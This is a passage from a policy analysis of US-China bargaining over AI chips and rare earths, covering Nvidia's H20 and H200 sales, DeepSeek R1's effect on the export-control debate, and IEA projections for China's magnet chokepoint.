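China also has leverage as a buyer. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the H20 reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible security flaws in the chip. According to news reports, officials advised Chinese companies in August to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In the quarter ending in October, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s and said large Chinese orders had not materialised.

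China also resisted imports of the H200. In January 2026, the press reported that Chinese authorities had told customs officers not to let the chip in and companies to buy it only when necessary. Beijing then approved a first batch for a few large technology companies. By controlling the quantity, it could let its best AI developers buy some of the chips while reserving much of the market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

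Beijing's refusal of the H20 is some evidence against a simple swap, because a government that had traded magnets for access to the chip would be unlikely to reject it within weeks. Beijing may still have made such a trade if it valued the precedent more than the H20 itself, or if it changed its mind after Lutnick talked about getting Chinese developers "addicted".

It may also have got China a better offer. American supporters of chip sales could argue that the H20 was too weak to keep Chinese customers, and in December 2025 Trump approved sales of the much faster H200. But Huang wanted that approval for his own reasons, and nobody has shown that Trump would have refused it if the H20 had sold well.

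### DeepSeek as an example

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou AI company that grew out of a hedge fund, influenced the American debate without making demands. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, and anyone could download it.

DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3. Its technical report said that V3's main training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which is about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour,

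2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

This figure left out the cost of buying the chips, earlier experiments and staff, but many people took it for the whole cost of competing with OpenAI. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent as investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company in American history at the time. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry.

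Opponents of export controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Supporters answered that DeepSeek's H800s were slowed-down chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's success was therefore evidence of a gap in the first controls and couldn't show much about the later ones. DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Amodei argued in an essay that DeepSeek's costs fitted the existing downward trend and that controls now mattered more, though he was writing about a competitor.

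R1 certainly led to some small decisions, such as the bans on DeepSeek's app on government devices that Texas, New York and Virginia issued within weeks. Its effect on chip policy is harder to establish. The diffusion rule came out a week before R1, so R1 can't have caused it. R1 more plausibly influenced the April 2025 restriction on the H20. That chip is slow at training but has fast memory, which suits it to running models like R1, and by late January officials were reportedly discussing whether to restrict it. But Biden's officials had also considered restricting it, and in its letter to Nvidia the government cited a different reason, the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. DeepSeek probably brought the restriction forward. Three months later, people who wanted to lift it cited DeepSeek as evidence that China was close behind and would manage without American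 chips.

### Where China's leverage stopped

None of the published terms of the London, Busan or 2026 agreements required an American AI developer to do anything. China used magnets to bargain over tariffs, blacklists and the sale of technology, and there is no sign that it asked the US to test models, report training runs or slow down. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to set minimum safety standards for AI and discussed superintelligence. It gives no terms for the agreement, which can't bind a developer until it has them.

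Chinese competition has affected American rules for developers indirectly, when officials have used it as an argument. Sacks cited the race with China to stop the May 2026 order, and the shorter testing period that followed is the clearest effect of that argument. DeepSeek didn't have decisive leverage over the order, because Sacks could have pointed to Alibaba or Moonshot, two other Chinese developers with strong models, if DeepSeek had never released R1. Trump rescinded Biden's reporting rules on the day R1 came out, but he had promised to do so more than a year earlier, so the release doesn't explain his decision. A rule that the administration was considering in November 2026 would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but it would mainly affect users of AI rather than developers.

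### How long the chokepoint could last

New American projects and higher output in Malaysia cut China's share of rare-earth refining from over 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025. The IEA expects it to fall to 70 per cent by 2035 if planned projects open on time. A 70 per cent share would no longer be a near monopoly by Fishman's standard.

Magnets will take longer. The IEA calculates that existing sites outside China, even with their planned expansions, would meet about half of the 2035 demand for mined rare earths in countries outside China, a quarter of the demand for refined rare earths and well under a fifth of the demand for magnets. Without new plants, these countries would still buy more than four-fifths of their magnets from China. Some of the machines for making magnets have very few suppliers outside China and can take years to arrive. The IEA puts the investment needed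 over the next decade at about $60 billion, which is small beside the possible losses, but private investors hesitate because Chinese producers have lower costs. On these figures, China will still have its chokepoint around 2027 to 2030, when *AI 2027* and its authors' later forecasts place the crucial decisions.

Buyers could weaken China's leverage sooner by using less. Japan cut its total rare-earth demand by 30 per cent after China restricted exports in 2010. Buyers could also stockpile. The IEA estimates that a reserve covering a year of the exposed imports of all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million. It would let factories keep running through a short dispute like the one in spring 2025. But China would have to supply most of the magnets, and it can limit how many it licenses for export.
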